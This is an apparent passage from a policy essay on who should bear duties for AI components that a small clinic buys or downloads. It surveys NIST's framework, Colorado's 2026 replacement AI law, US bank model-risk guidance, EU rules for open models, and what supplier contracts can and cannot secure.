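NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. Govern 6 recommends policies for risks from third-party software and data, and backup plans in case a high-risk third-party system fails. Map 4 recommends identifying the risks of each component and the controls on it. Manage 3 recommends monitoring third-party resources, including pre-trained models, after launch. A clinic that traces its models, keeps a tested backup and replays a set of calls every week is already doing much of this. But the framework doesn't require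 suppliers to answer the clinic's questions.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, and would have required annual impact assessments. The state repealed it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

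Developers will also have to give deployers technical documentation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). How much this helps may depend on the disclosure rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the law. In early December 2026, Colorado's deployers therefore have no duties under it yet. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, points out that following NIST's framework will no longer give them a statutory defence.

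### Banks and the models they buy

American banks have had guidance on models they buy from vendors for much longer than most deployers. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the three federal banking regulators had replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new guidance covers the testing, validation and monitoring of models, including those from vendors. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model therefore still needs to check it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the expectations for validating vendors' models as more streamlined than before.

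The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers how a bank should validate a statistical model it buys to predict loan defaults, but not a language model it buys to build a customer assistant, although the bank probably knows less about how the language model works. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of generative AI, and in July the consultancy CRA (2026) still described that request as planned.

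The banking approach would partly suit the clinic because it makes validation the user's job even when a vendor built the model, and scales the effort to how much depends on the result. But the clinic, which has an IT contractor one day a week, lacks the staff and buying power that let a large bank validate models and make vendors answer questions.

### Who should bear the burden

The case for placing most duties on deployers is that they choose how the models are used, and suppliers can't test for every use in advance. If the law held suppliers responsible for every use, many might forbid medical uses altogether, and volunteers might stop publishing open models.

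The argument for placing more legal duties on suppliers is that they have the training data and test logs, and only they can repair a closed model. A supplier can investigate a fault once for thousands of customers, who would otherwise each have to find it themselves. Small deployers are also the least able to do this work. Byte Back (2026) reports that critics of Colorado's 2024 law objected to its potential burdens on businesses adopting AI. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the state's new law removes obligations from both developers and deployers, rather than moving those burdens to suppliers.

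Much of this disagreement depends on whether the danger comes from the model or from its use. In practice it often comes from both, as when the recogniser drops the "not" on a noisy line. Neither the supplier nor the deployer can estimate such a risk alone, so it seems sensible to require suppliers to disclose test results, known failures and version changes, and to require deployers to test the assembled system.

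EU law comes fairly close to this division for paid general-purpose models, except that Annex XII omits test results. The larger gap is that the law exempts open components. Lawmakers had good reason to exempt them, since a researcher whose speech recogniser has 50,000 downloads can't negotiate with every user. But publishing one page of known failures would take the researcher an afternoon, and requiring that would be a much lighter duty than requiring signed agreements. Even this duty might discourage some people from publishing their models, so lawmakers could limit it to widely used ones.

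### What contracts can and cannot fix

The clinic can use its contract with the language model's supplier to get much of what the law leaves out. It can ask for test results, advance notice of new versions, limits on keeping transcripts, and prompt warnings when other customers report dangerous errors. The contract can also settle who pays if something goes wrong. The AI Office may publish free, voluntary model contract terms for agreements with suppliers of components, which would help clinics that can't afford a specialist lawyer.

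Article 25 also lets the parties use a contract to allocate the provider's obligations differently when a company only puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market. It has no such wording for companies that substantially modify a system or change its purpose. The clinic also can't use a contract to give up its role as provider of a system it assembled itself. It remains responsible to the regulator even if a supplier agrees to reimburse its fines.

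Contracts also don't help when the deployer has no one to negotiate with. The clinic downloaded three of its models under standard licences, and their publishers may never reply to an email. Even a willing supplier can promise only what it knows, and the retrieval model's supplier may not know what data went into the base model.

The clinic's tested spare model and weekly test calls will protect patients better than a right to sue the supplier, because compensation comes too late for a caller who received bad advice.
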